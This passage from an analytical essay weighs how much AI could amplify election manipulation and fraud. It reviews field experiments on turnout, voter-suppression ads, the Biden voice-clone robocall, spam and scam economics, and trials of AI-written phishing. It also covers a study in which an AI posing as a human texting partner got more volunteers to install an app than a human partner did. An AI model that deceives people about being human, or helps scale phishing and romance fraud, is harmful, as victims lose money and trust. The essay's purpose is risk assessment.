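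Choosing people whose actions would be most valuable to an attacker takes much less information than finding people who are easy to persuade. Polls and past results show which states are close, and a company's website may list its finance staff. Rules that restrict the use of personal data would therefore hamper an attacker who tailors messages or searches for responsive people far more than one who targets a close state such as Arizona.

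The two aims can also conflict, because the people most worth deceiving may be harder to fool. Finance clerks may have had training in spotting false invoices, and voters in a close state hear from both campaigns every day. The attacker therefore needs the targets with the highest product of two factors, the chance of fooling them and the gain from doing so. A clerk who is half as likely to be fooled as an ordinary person, but can transfer 100 times as much money, is still worth 50 times as much to a fraudster.

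Studies that report only a population-wide average can easily miss the effects of concentrated campaigns. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for often neglecting effects on the groups that campaigns target, such as non-white voters shown adverts meant to discourage them from voting.

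## Field experiments on turnout and vote choice

American election offices record who voted but not how they voted, so experiments that assign campaign messages at random can measure turnout unusually well. They don't have to rely on people to answer a survey, remember a letter or be honest about having voted. Some countries' records are nearly complete. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016) used voter lists from Denmark's 2013 local elections, which showed whether each of 4.36 million people, about 99% of those eligible, had voted.

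Until the late 1990s most of the evidence came from surveys. Gerber and Green (2014), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, describe an influential 1993 study that estimated, from people's own reports, that contact with a campaign raised turnout by about ten percentage points. But campaigns prefer to contact people who usually vote, so part of that gap would have existed anyway. Gerber and Green split such a comparison into two parts:

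**gap in turnout between people contacted and everyone else = effect of the contact + selection bias**

The people a campaign contacts might have voted at a different rate from everyone else even without contact, and that difference is selection bias. Suppose 70% of the people contacted vote and 60% of the others do. If 68% of the contacted group would have voted anyway, the campaign added two percentage points and the other eight are selection bias. Random assignment removes this bias on average. Surveys had another weakness, since people who wrongly say they voted also tend to over-report hearing from campaigns.

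Even a randomised experiment can mislead if it is tiny. On the eve of the 1984 presidential election, psychologists asked 32 students to predict whether they would vote, and later reported that this had raised turnout by more than 20 percentage points. In 2011, other researchers reported that asking people about being "a voter", rather than about voting, raised turnout by 11% in one experiment with 88 people and 14% in another with 214. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) recount in *Big if true* that sceptics then ran a large field experiment and found roughly no effect from the wording. When the original researchers objected that the elections had not been competitive enough, the sceptics ran two more experiments in closer races and again found no effect.

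Gelman and his co-authors say that turnout campaigns usually raise turnout by zero to four percentage points, and that no technique consistently does better. Anyone who claims that an AI has found a phrase that raises turnout by ten points should have to explain why hundreds of field experiments did not find it.

### What raises turnout

In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American field experiments and grouped them by salience, meaning how much public interest an election attracts. They counted general elections for Congress, with or without a presidential race, as high-salience and all other elections, including primaries and local contests, as low-salience. The effects below are in percentage points.

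| Tactic | Low-salience elections | High-salience elections | High-salience, averaged over everyone targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing | 4.58 | 3.05 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Calls by volunteers | 3.62 | 2.28 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Calls by paid staff | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Social-pressure mail | 2.45 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Other mail | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Texts from an unfamiliar sender | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

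For canvassing and calls, the first two columns of figures give the effect among people reached. For mail and texts, they give the intention-to-treat effect, because researchers can't tell who read the message. These two sets of numbers are not comparable, so the last column multiplies the canvassing and call effects by realistic contact rates to allow comparison across all the tactics. Canvassers reach 25% to 30% of the people on their lists, volunteer callers 10% to 12%, and paid callers about 6%, the share that professional phone centres reached in 2018.

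Canvassing appears more than twice as effective as social-pressure mail among the people it reaches, but the letters produce more votes per person targeted. Canvassers would have to reach over 45% of the people on their list to match the letters in a high-salience election. Paid callers could not match the letters even if everyone answered the phone.

Social-pressure mail reminds people that whether they vote is a public record, and some versions show the recipient's own record or the neighbours'. It is about five times as effective as other mail at raising turnout. The information in such a letter can all be true, and a campaign can print it from a database without a language model. Some political scientists worry about a backlash against the sender. The estimate for high-salience mail rests on only five experiments.

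Mann and Haenschen report that effects are 33% to 76% smaller in high-salience elections, though the reductions for the six tactics in the table run from 33% to 62%. The 76% probably comes from automated calls, which researchers have tested only twice in such elections. The estimates for any one tactic are also rough. For canvassing, the plausible ranges are 3.0 to 6.2 points in low-salience elections and 1.2 to 4.9 in high-salience ones, which overlap a good deal. But all six tactics have smaller estimated effects in high-salience elections, which is more convincing than any single comparison.

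There are two likely reasons for the decline. People who don't vote even in big elections tend to care less about politics, which makes them harder to persuade to vote. Also, in a big election several other campaigns are contacting both the treatment group and the control group, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding one more message.

The study of European canvassing doesn't fit this neatly. It found almost no relationship between control-group turnout and effect size in Europe, and only a very weak one in the United States. Mann and Haenschen prefer to classify elections by type, because control-group turnout also depends on which voters the researchers picked. Canvassing does seem to work less well in Europe. The average effect among people reached was 0.78 points there (with a margin of error that includes zero), compared with 2.5 points in the American experiments. A forecast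 for a European election based on American figures will probably be too high.

Researchers know least about presidential elections, the ones that worry people most. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years, when mail without social pressure raised turnout by an average of 0.05 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Researchers often avoid these elections because small effects are hard to detect in them, and campaigns may not disclose their failures or their best methods.

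Nearly all these experiments tried to get people to vote, while the threat models are mostly about keeping people from voting. The effects need not be the same size in both directions. A message can lower turnout, even by accident. *Email Mobilization Messages Suppress Turnout Among Black and Latino Voters* (2023) is an addendum to an experiment from the 2016 general election in which emails encouraging people to vote had the opposite effect on those two groups.

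### Changing how people vote

The secret ballot makes vote choice much harder to study. Researchers either survey voters afterwards or randomise whole areas and compare the published results. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) took the second approach, randomly choosing which Florida ZIP codes would get a Democratic group's adverts on Facebook and Instagram in 2018. People saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times. The paper reports very small effects, but the estimate is imprecise. A later comparison of such studies converts the estimate to a loss of 0.4 votes per thousand showings, with a margin of error of about 16 votes either way.

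One experiment like that is not conclusive, so the best evidence comes from pooling many. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. Contact several months before an election can look promising, but the effect had worn off by election day, according to a summary of the results in Mother Jones. The effects in the chatbot experiments faded similarly.

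Some campaigns can persuade voters even if the average effect is zero. In a summary of the same research, Kalla and Broockman describe experiments that the canvassing organisation Working America ran early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. Those voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, using the early results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing by polling, experience and intuition.

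This is the selection effect that a concentrated attack would need, measured in a real campaign. To use it, an attacker would have to run proper field experiments months in advance and have enough conversations to learn from them. AI conversations could make this cheaper if voters agreed to have them. The 5.6 votes are per conversation, not per voter on the list.

The turnout experiments look more encouraging for an attacker than these results do. An ordinary letter raises turnout by only a few tenths of a percentage point, but that is more than campaigns usually achieve when they ask people to switch sides in a general election. Like the petition experiments, this suggests that getting sympathisers to act is easier than converting opponents.

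### Two million voters in 2020

Critics sometimes say that field experiments expose people to too little campaigning to show an effect. An experiment in 2020 tested much heavier exposure. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and withheld the adverts from a randomly chosen control group.

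In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues compared the official voting records of the treatment and control groups. The study covered 1,999,282 people, about 288,000 of them in the control group. Acronym had targeted people whom statistical models rated as persuadable, neither certain to vote nor certain to abstain, and less attentive to politics or less educated. People in the treatment group were shown adverts an average of 754 times each.

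The campaign changed turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.24 points. So eight months of advertising had close to no overall effect on whether these people voted.

The average effect combines slightly different effects on the two sides. Acronym had scored each voter from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to support Trump, and the study included voters who scored between 30 and 70. Among those scoring 30 to 40, who leaned towards Biden, the adverts raised turnout by 0.4 points. Among those scoring 60 to 70, who leaned towards Trump, the adverts lowered it by 0.3 points. The 0.7-point difference between the groups is only just statistically significant.

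The fall among Trump leaners is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figures. Its standard error is 0.3 points, as large as the estimate itself, so the fall isn't distinguishable from zero without the comparison with Biden leaners. Aggarwal and her co-authors had planned to compare people by party registration, but used the Trump scores because registration was missing for 72% of participants. That was a sensible substitute, but choosing a comparison after the fact gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck. The largest differences were in early voting, which Aggarwal's team describes as an exploratory finding.

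If the effect on Trump leaners is real, the adverts may have lowered some people's opinion of Trump until they preferred not to vote, or they may have reduced enthusiasm without changing anyone's opinion of him. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows how the participants voted.

*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. The most visible one removes a stray word that made the audience "1,993,216 million" people. Another changes Acronym's share of all Facebook spending on federal races that year from 0.67% to 0.68%. With so small a share, even 754 showings added little to what voters in these states were already seeing.

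In an independent reanalysis, *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the published results from the original data and code. They then used a causal forest, a machine learning method that builds many decision trees to find which kinds of people respond differently. They estimated larger effects with this method, and the effects were statistically significant on average and for nearly every group.

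Geissler and his colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the method and say that it doesn't undermine the original findings. Still, the finding of "no average effect" depends partly on how one analyses the data. The simple comparison deserves more weight because it needs fewer assumptions in a randomised experiment, but the average effect is less certain than it first appears.

The errata also give the campaign's cost, $4.46 per voter in the audience. At that price, a 0.4-point effect works out to about $1,100 for each additional Biden leaner who voted, and a 0.3-point effect to about $1,500 for each Trump leaner who stayed at home. These figures attribute the campaign's entire cost to its effects on turnout, although Acronym mainly wanted to change minds.

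Aggarwal and colleagues use their results to dismiss the idea that Russia's 2016 Facebook advertising, which cost about $150,000, changed turnout enough to affect the election. At $1,500 per abstention, that budget would have stopped about 100 people from voting. Russian adverts that openly called for a boycott may have worked better than Acronym's, which didn't ask anyone to abstain. But even if they were 50 times as cost-effective, they would have stopped only about 5,000 people from voting nationwide.

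### Taking political adverts away

Researchers can also measure the effect of a whole campaign by withholding its adverts from some people. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks before the vote. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. For a further Facebook group, they removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own lists or data.

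Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or donations, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. Removing only the list-targeted adverts also made no reliable difference, which counts against the idea that this kind of targeting is unusually powerful.

Allcott and colleagues write that their results rule out turnout effects above 0.0069 percentage points, which would mean the adverts had almost no effect on turnout. The units are probably wrong, because an experiment of this size can't be that precise, and they write in an earlier draft that they designed it to detect a change of about 1.5 percentage points in self-reported turnout. If 0.0069 is a proportion, the limit is 0.69 percentage points.

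The results from official records are even less precise. Read in the same way, they are consistent with anything from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.3 points from seeing the adverts, for Facebook users of both parties together. That range is too wide for the experiment to confirm or contradict the effects of 0.3 and 0.4 points in the Acronym study.

The adverts were also a poor test of demobilisation. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political adverts over the six weeks, far fewer than Acronym's audience saw over eight months. Of the presidential adverts, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade, and most went to people who already supported the party paying for them. An attacker trying to stop the other side's supporters from voting would target those supporters with a different message.

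The same experiment was very large, but it could still have missed an effect big enough to make the adverts worth buying. Allcott and colleagues calculate that their data are consistent with up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising. An earlier study estimated that television advertising produced about six votes per $1,000.

### Voter-suppression adverts in 2016

Young Mie Kim (also one of Allcott's co-authors) and three other researchers make the strongest claim that targeted messages keep people from voting. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, they tracked Facebook adverts with a tool that worked like an ad blocker but recorded adverts instead of hiding them. The tool ran on volunteers' computers for the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign, and 10,441 of the volunteers completed a survey. A data company later matched the volunteers to official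 voting records.

The researchers identified 59,771 voter-suppression adverts, all from sponsors that had not reported their activity to the federal authorities. Some called for a boycott of the election. Others gave false information about voting; one campaign, for example, posed as Hillary Clinton's and told people to avoid the line and "vote from home". The count also includes adverts that promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate the recipient was likely to support, which many people would call ordinary negative campaigning.

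The evidence on who received the suppression adverts is good. Non-white people in battleground states received more of them, particularly in counties where minorities made up most of the adult population, and income, education and party did not explain the difference. Russia's Internet Research Agency had aimed some of its adverts at Facebook users interested in subjects such as Martin Luther King. Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that the targeted group saw nearly ten times as many suppression adverts as white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states.

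The evidence on turnout is much weaker, because nobody assigned the adverts at random. The researchers weighted the people who saw no adverts to match those who saw at least one on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party, interest in particular issues and past voting. After weighting, 65.89% of people who saw an advert voted, compared with 67.75% of those who saw none, a difference of 1.86 percentage points.

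They argue that self-selection can't explain the gap, because people see a Facebook advert only if somebody targets them. That still leaves the problem Gerber and Green described, but in the opposite direction. A sponsor who wants people to boycott an election will target those already disillusioned with it, who would vote less often even without the advert. The 35 characteristics capture some of this but probably not all.

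In one of several checks, Kim and her colleagues tested whether seeing the adverts in 2016 "predicted" turnout in 2012, which the adverts couldn't have affected, and found no sign that it did. This makes it less likely that the sponsors had simply found habitual non-voters. But it does little to rule out that they had found people who voted happily for Barack Obama in 2012 and had lost interest by 2016, the people a boycott campaign would most want to reach.

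Another check is harder to reconcile with a real effect. The researchers found no significant difference in turnout between people who saw suppression adverts and people who saw no political adverts. Turnout was lower among people who saw suppression adverts than among people who saw only other political adverts, but that difference was not significant either. Each of these comparisons uses fewer people than the original one, so a true effect could have gone undetected. But ordinary campaigns aim their adverts at likely voters, so some of the original gap may exist because the unexposed group contained many likely voters.

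The "actual turnout records" were also limited, because they could only be used to identify people who had definitely voted. For volunteers who did not match a record, the researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate who had stayed at home and who was missing from the records.

Two figures from the study were repeated more widely than the 1.86 points. The first is that turnout was 14.2% lower in the targeted group. The researchers' media brief lists this under "target-level effects", which makes it sound like an effect of the adverts. But the figure compares non-white people who saw the adverts in minority counties of battleground states with white people who did not see them in other counties of other states. White turnout was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout across the country in 2016, so a large gap would have existed without any adverts.

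The study's estimate for the targeted group is even larger, a drop in turnout of 17.3 points, or about one person in six. The researchers warn that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise. An effect of that size would be more than four times the most that turnout campaigns can reliably achieve, and far larger than any effect Acronym achieved with 754 showings per person. Selection bias, chance or both are more likely explanations than a real effect of the advert.

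The other figure is in Barncard's article, a university news release, which says the adverts may have kept about 4.7 million people from voting. The study doesn't show the calculation, but 4.7 million is 1.86% of about 250 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States in 2016. The researchers seem to have applied the effect on people who saw the adverts to every adult in the country. In the same passage they equate Clinton's two-point lead in the popular vote with 4.9 million votes, which implies the same base. Her actual lead was about 2.9 million, because far fewer than 250 million people voted.

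This amounts to setting the share exposed in the harm equation to 100%. If one adult in five had seen the adverts (an invented share), the total would fall to 930,000, and even that figure assumes the whole 1.86 points is causal.

Kim and her colleagues' criticism of averages is fair, since the near-zero result in the Acronym experiment concealed opposite movements on the two sides. They also acknowledge that observational data limit what they can conclude about causes. Their work is best used as evidence that hostile sponsors can deliver demobilising messages to a chosen group. The randomised experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect, and they suggest tenths of a point.

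### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, arranged the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, and in 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression.

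There seems to be no published estimate of how many people the call kept at home. Nobody kept a random control group. Biden won so easily as a write-in candidate that even a fairly large effect would not have changed the outcome, so his win doesn't show that the call had no effect.

Earlier experiments suggest roughly how many votes the fake Biden calls could have prevented. Mann and Haenschen found that automated calls reminding people to vote raised turnout by 0.58 percentage points in low-salience elections, though this estimate rests on five experiments. If the fake Biden calls lowered turnout by the same amount, 25,000 of them would have prevented 145 votes. False advice in a president's voice may well have a larger effect than a routine reminder, but even an effect ten times as large would have prevented only 1,450 votes.

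Only the familiar voice was new. Calls that discourage people from voting did not need AI, and on election day in 2020 voters in battleground states received recorded calls telling them to "stay safe, stay home". The marginal effect of voice cloning is the difference in effect between calls that use a cloned familiar voice and calls that don't, which nobody has measured. Researchers could partly test this without harm by randomly assigning voters to get a genuine voting reminder in either a famous person's voice or a stranger's.

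### AI messages and recorded turnout

By the end of 2026, researchers had tested several AI systems on voters, but none of the published trials seems to have used official turnout records. The closest is a study of BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions about California's November 2024 ballot measures using the official voter guide. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californians either the chatbot or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions, but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which way they voted.

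*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide* (2026) reports a more positive result from 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot said they were more likely to vote. However, stated intentions are a poor measure of turnout, and many effects found in turnout surveys have shrunk in the field. Macdonald (2026) describes a third project, in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party discussed their priorities with a chatbot that explained where the parties stood, and they learned a lot from it.

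All three systems were designed to inform people, so they also provide little evidence about chatbots built to mobilise one side or discourage the other. The campaigns that used AI texting in 2026 could easily have tested this. They already had lists of voters, and only needed to exclude a random part of each list from the texting and check turnout records afterwards.

We can make a rough guess from existing figures at what such a trial would find. A plain text from an unfamiliar sender raises turnout by about 0.22 points in a high-salience election. One company's figures suggested that about one text in 100 leads to a conversation with the chatbot. If those conversations had as large an effect as a canvasser's visit (3.05 points), they would add 0.03 points across everyone texted. Most of the effect would then come from the reminder itself, which campaigns could send long before they had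 AI. If the conversations had as large an effect as the most successful petition chatbots (about 20 points), they would add 0.2 points and nearly double the effect of the text.

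## Fraud, where one victim in many thousands is enough

If AI texting raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points, it would produce one extra vote for every 500 people on the list, and the campaign might still wonder whether it was worth the money. A fraudster can profit from a response rate 200 times smaller, or one person in 100,000. Each victim adds to the harm from fraud, which doesn't depend on reaching a threshold such as an election's winning margin. Unless police or banks stop them, fraudsters can keep going for as long as the next batch of messages brings in more than it costs.

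### From first contact to payment

Frauds that start with a message mostly go through the same stages. The fraudster contacts people, some of them reply, some of those come to trust the fraudster, and some of those pay. People drop out all the way along, and the conversion rate is what remains at the end:

**conversion rate = share who see the message × share of those who reply × share of repliers who come to trust the sender × share of those who pay**

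In a hypothetical example, a fraudster sends a million messages and 200,000 people see them. One in 100 of those people replies, which starts 2,000 conversations. One in 20 of those who reply comes to believe the story, and one in ten believers pays. That makes ten victims, or one for every 100,000 messages.

Counting only replies would give 200 times as many "successes" as there were people who lost money. Phishing means sending messages that pretend to come from someone trustworthy in order to get money or information. Trials of phishing usually count clicks, which are misleading in the same way, because a person who clicks on a link may close the page a second later and lose nothing.

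Whether ten victims are enough depends on what they pay and what the messages cost. Counting only the cost of making contact, a fraud is profitable if

**conversion rate × average take > cost per contact**

A fraudster who spends one cent per message and gets $1,000 from each victim breaks even with one victim per 100,000 messages. The invented delivery-fee scam got $2,000 from each victim and had one victim per 50,000 texts, so it brought in four cents per text.

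Real victims often lose far more than $1,000. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives the number of complaints and the total losses for each type of crime. Dividing losses by complaints gives an average loss, and from that one can work out how many one-cent messages a single victim would pay for:

| Type of crime | Average loss per complaint | One-cent messages one victim would pay for |
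|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | $1,127 | 113,000 |
| Government impersonation | $24,610 | 2.5 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $40,126 | 4.0 million |
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | 11.9 million |
| Business email compromise | $123,005 | 12.3 million |

Business email compromise is fraud against companies that make bank transfers, like the false invoices in the finance clerk example. These averages are rough. They include people who complained but lost nothing, and people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. Fraudsters also have to pay for laundering the money. Even so, sending millions of messages can be profitable if only one succeeds and it leads to an investment fraud. The cost of everything that comes after the message usually prevents this.

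### Spam in 2008

The most complete measurement of such a sequence dates from the spring of 2008, when computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that its owners used to send spam. They altered some of the emails so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, then recorded what visitors did there. The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another tried to trick people into running a harmful program disguised as postcard software.

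| Stage | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Emails accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| People who went on to buy, or to run the program | 28 | 316 |
| Addresses per conversion | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

Most recipients never saw these emails, so better writing would not have persuaded them. Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of the emails, and spam filters caught most of the rest. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about seven in every 100,000 pharmacy emails into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none.

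Clicks are also a poor measure of how often spam succeeds. One visitor in 376 tried to buy from the pharmacy, while one in 12 ran the fake postcard program. Visitors were therefore 31 times as likely to do what the spammers wanted when it cost them no money.

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,732, or about $8 per million emails. At the time, spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million, so a customer would have spent about ten dollars for each dollar of sales. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, which would have made each extra email nearly free. The researchers had seen about 1.5% of the network's activity, and estimated sales across all of it at roughly $3.5 million a year.

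The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and the rates are now 18 years old. The pharmacy was also selling something, which isn't the same as fraud. But the campaign shows that one success in 12 million attempts can support a business if contact costs almost nothing and the sale needs no conversation.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

Most large frauds need a conversation, and for most of the history of email a person had to write every reply. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this labor to explain why scammers who promise a share of some hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, which many people associate with exactly this scam. On a website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. The scammers already invent the rest of the story, so they could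 surely also claim to be from somewhere else.

Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, argued that the scam's bad reputation helps the fraudster. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers it takes up hours of his time. He wastes that time on people who ask questions for a week and then realise that it is a scam. An absurd story puts most of them off before they reply, and the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but the fraudster would lose more on the wasted conversations than he gained from the extra victims.

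The model behind this is simple. Suppose that a share *d* of the population would pay if pursued, that each of them brings a net gain *G*, and that pursuing anybody costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is then profitable only if

**d > C / (G + C)**

This is equivalent to the break-even condition, because the net gain plus the cost is the total amount taken from the victim. If 1% of people would pay, the net gain from a victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a conversation.

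When that condition fails, the fraudster has to choose whom to pursue, and some potential victims escape. In one of Herley's examples, the net gain is nine times the cost, and the fraudster can tell a person who would pay from one who wouldn't 90% of the time when shown one of each. If one person in ten would pay, his most profitable plan is to pursue 82% of the potential victims. If only one in 100 would pay, his best plan is to pursue 34% of them, because finding the others would mean talking to too many people who never pay. Actual victims therefore become 24 times rarer when potential victims become ten times rarer.

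Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners with no money send the Nigerian emails and mostly fail, while a few better emails earn most of the profit. The objection to his explanation is fair, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

There is also some evidence that fraudsters think about wasted time the way Herley supposed. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting, a fraud in which the operator spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Workers dropped people early if they seemed poor, slow to reply or persistently doubtful, to save effort for better prospects. However, they filtered people during the conversation rather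 than with an absurd first message.

### What changes when AI holds the conversation

If an AI can write the replies, *C* falls, and Herley's reasoning runs the other way. Take a million people, of whom 10,000 would each pay $200 if pursued. A conversation costs $20 when a person conducts it and $2 when an AI does (all these numbers are invented). For the same fairly good judge of people, the most profitable plans are:

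| | $20 a conversation | $2 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 3,400 | 8,180 |
| Other people pursued for nothing | 12,900 | 180,200 |
| Spending on conversations | $326,000 | $377,000 |
| Profit | $354,000 | $1,259,000 |

The AI in this example is no more persuasive than the person it replaces, but the number of victims still more than doubles because it is now worth pursuing people who look like poor prospects. Fourteen times as many people are drawn into pointless conversations. The fraudster also has less reason to scare off doubters, so first messages should become more believable.

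Cheaper conversation also lets people become fraudsters who could not have afforded a long run of failures before. In another of Herley's examples, a fraudster finds one victim per 1,000 attempts on average, pays $20 an attempt and starts with $10,000. That covers 500 attempts, and there is a 60% chance that none of them finds a victim. If an attempt cost $1, the same budget would cover 10,000 attempts, and the chance of finding nobody would be about one in 22,000.

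Chatbots weaken one defence against fraud. Scambaiters answer fraudulent emails to waste the sender's time, and Herley suggested doing this on a larger scale, since fake victims make real ones harder to find. If a conversation costs the fraudster $2 instead of $20, each one wasted on a fake victim does a tenth of the damage. But defenders can use chatbots too, so they could hold far more of these conversations than before.

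The main uncertainty is how much the cost of fraud has fallen. Gressel and colleagues mapped a scam company of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, mostly through scripted text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. But nobody described a fraud that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

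For an organisation that forces people to work, then, AI may so far have made conversations better or faster without making them much cheaper. The saving is larger for a fraudster who has no captive workforce, and it should grow for everyone as AI prices fall. The payment stage is a second limit. All the companies in the interviews handed targets over to senior staff once the targets trusted the operator, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. If AI produced ten times as many trusting targets, the senior staff couldn't deal with them all, and the fraudster would have to train more specialists, automate the last stage as well, or go back to being choosy about targets.

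### AI-written phishing

For the early stages there are controlled trials. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, compared generic phishing emails with emails written by GPT from a few facts about the recipient, emails that people designed with a set of rules called the V-Triad, and emails that combined the two approaches. In a later trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and others compared ordinary scam emails with personalised ones written by human experts, by AI alone, and by AI with some human help. (Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.) The share of people who clicked was:

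| Emails | 2023 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (control group) | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts or human-designed rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help or rules | 43–81% | 56% |

AI did much worse than the human method in the first trial but matched the experts in the second. The control groups also clicked at different rates, so part of the change may come from differences in the participants or the comparison emails. But AI's lead over the generic emails clearly grew, from somewhere between a few and about two dozen percentage points to 42. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

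In the 2024 trial, a fraudster who already employed an expert would gain nothing per email from using AI and would benefit only by saving money. One who would otherwise have sent the generic email would see the click rate rise from 12% to 54%. The trial's automated research tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of participants, so the fraudster wouldn't need to pay a person for research either. In the 2023 paper, Heiding and colleagues also concluded that language models increase the incentive to phish by making it cheaper.

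Most of the uncertainty about how much money the extra clicks would bring in comes from what happens after the click, which the trials did not measure. If one clicker in 376 paid, as with the pharmacy's visitors in 2008, a click rate of 54% would mean about 14 victims per 10,000 emails, and a rate of 12% would mean about three. If clickers became victims as often as visitors to the postcard site ran its program, the figures would be roughly 450 and 100.

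Herley's argument also gives a reason to expect losses to grow more slowly than clicks. Someone who clicks on a crude scam email has already ignored several warning signs. A good email also attracts more careful people, who are more likely to stop when the page asks for a card number. If clicks rose by a factor of 4.5, losses would therefore rise by a smaller factor.

The trials also leave out most of what stops spam from working. Even the generic emails in the 2024 trial got clicks from 12% of participants, about 4,000 times the rate at which Storm's pharmacy emails brought visitors to the website. The writing can hardly explain that difference. People in a trial have working addresses, and the emails presumably reach them. Applying a click rate of 54% to a list of ten million addresses is the same mistake as applying a survey effect to a whole electorate.

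### Getting people to trust and comply

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports a behavioural experiment on the stage where the target starts to cooperate. The experiment exposed 644 older adults to an imitation of a real government impersonation scam. Of the participants, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group, or about 12% of the whole sample, gave away personal information that could have compromised them. Vulnerability varied with cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams, but people without cognitive impairment were vulnerable too.

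Nobody in the experiment lost money, and giving out information is an earlier stage than handing over savings. But a scam needs so few victims to break even that it would still be profitable if most of these people backed out. If only one in 1,000 of those who gave information went on to lose $1,000, there would be 12 victims per 100,000 people approached, enough to cover a cost of 12 cents per person. An email costs far less than that, though 12 cents wouldn't buy much of a human caller's time. The experiment did not test AI, but it is evidence about how many people are vulnerable, which matters more as it becomes cheaper to approach all of them.

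The trial by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to testing AI in the trust stage. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about online relationships. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI system that the volunteers believed was human, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

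On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% did so, compared with 18% when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on overall trust, and particularly on emotional trust. They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one said talking to it was "almost addictive".

This is an alarming result from a very small study. The percentages amount to roughly ten people against four, and the gap of about six could be luck, depending on how many people installed both apps. The apps were also different, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle app for the human, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, without the months of practice that real operators have or the threats that drive many of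 them. Gressel and colleagues point out that real operators might do better.

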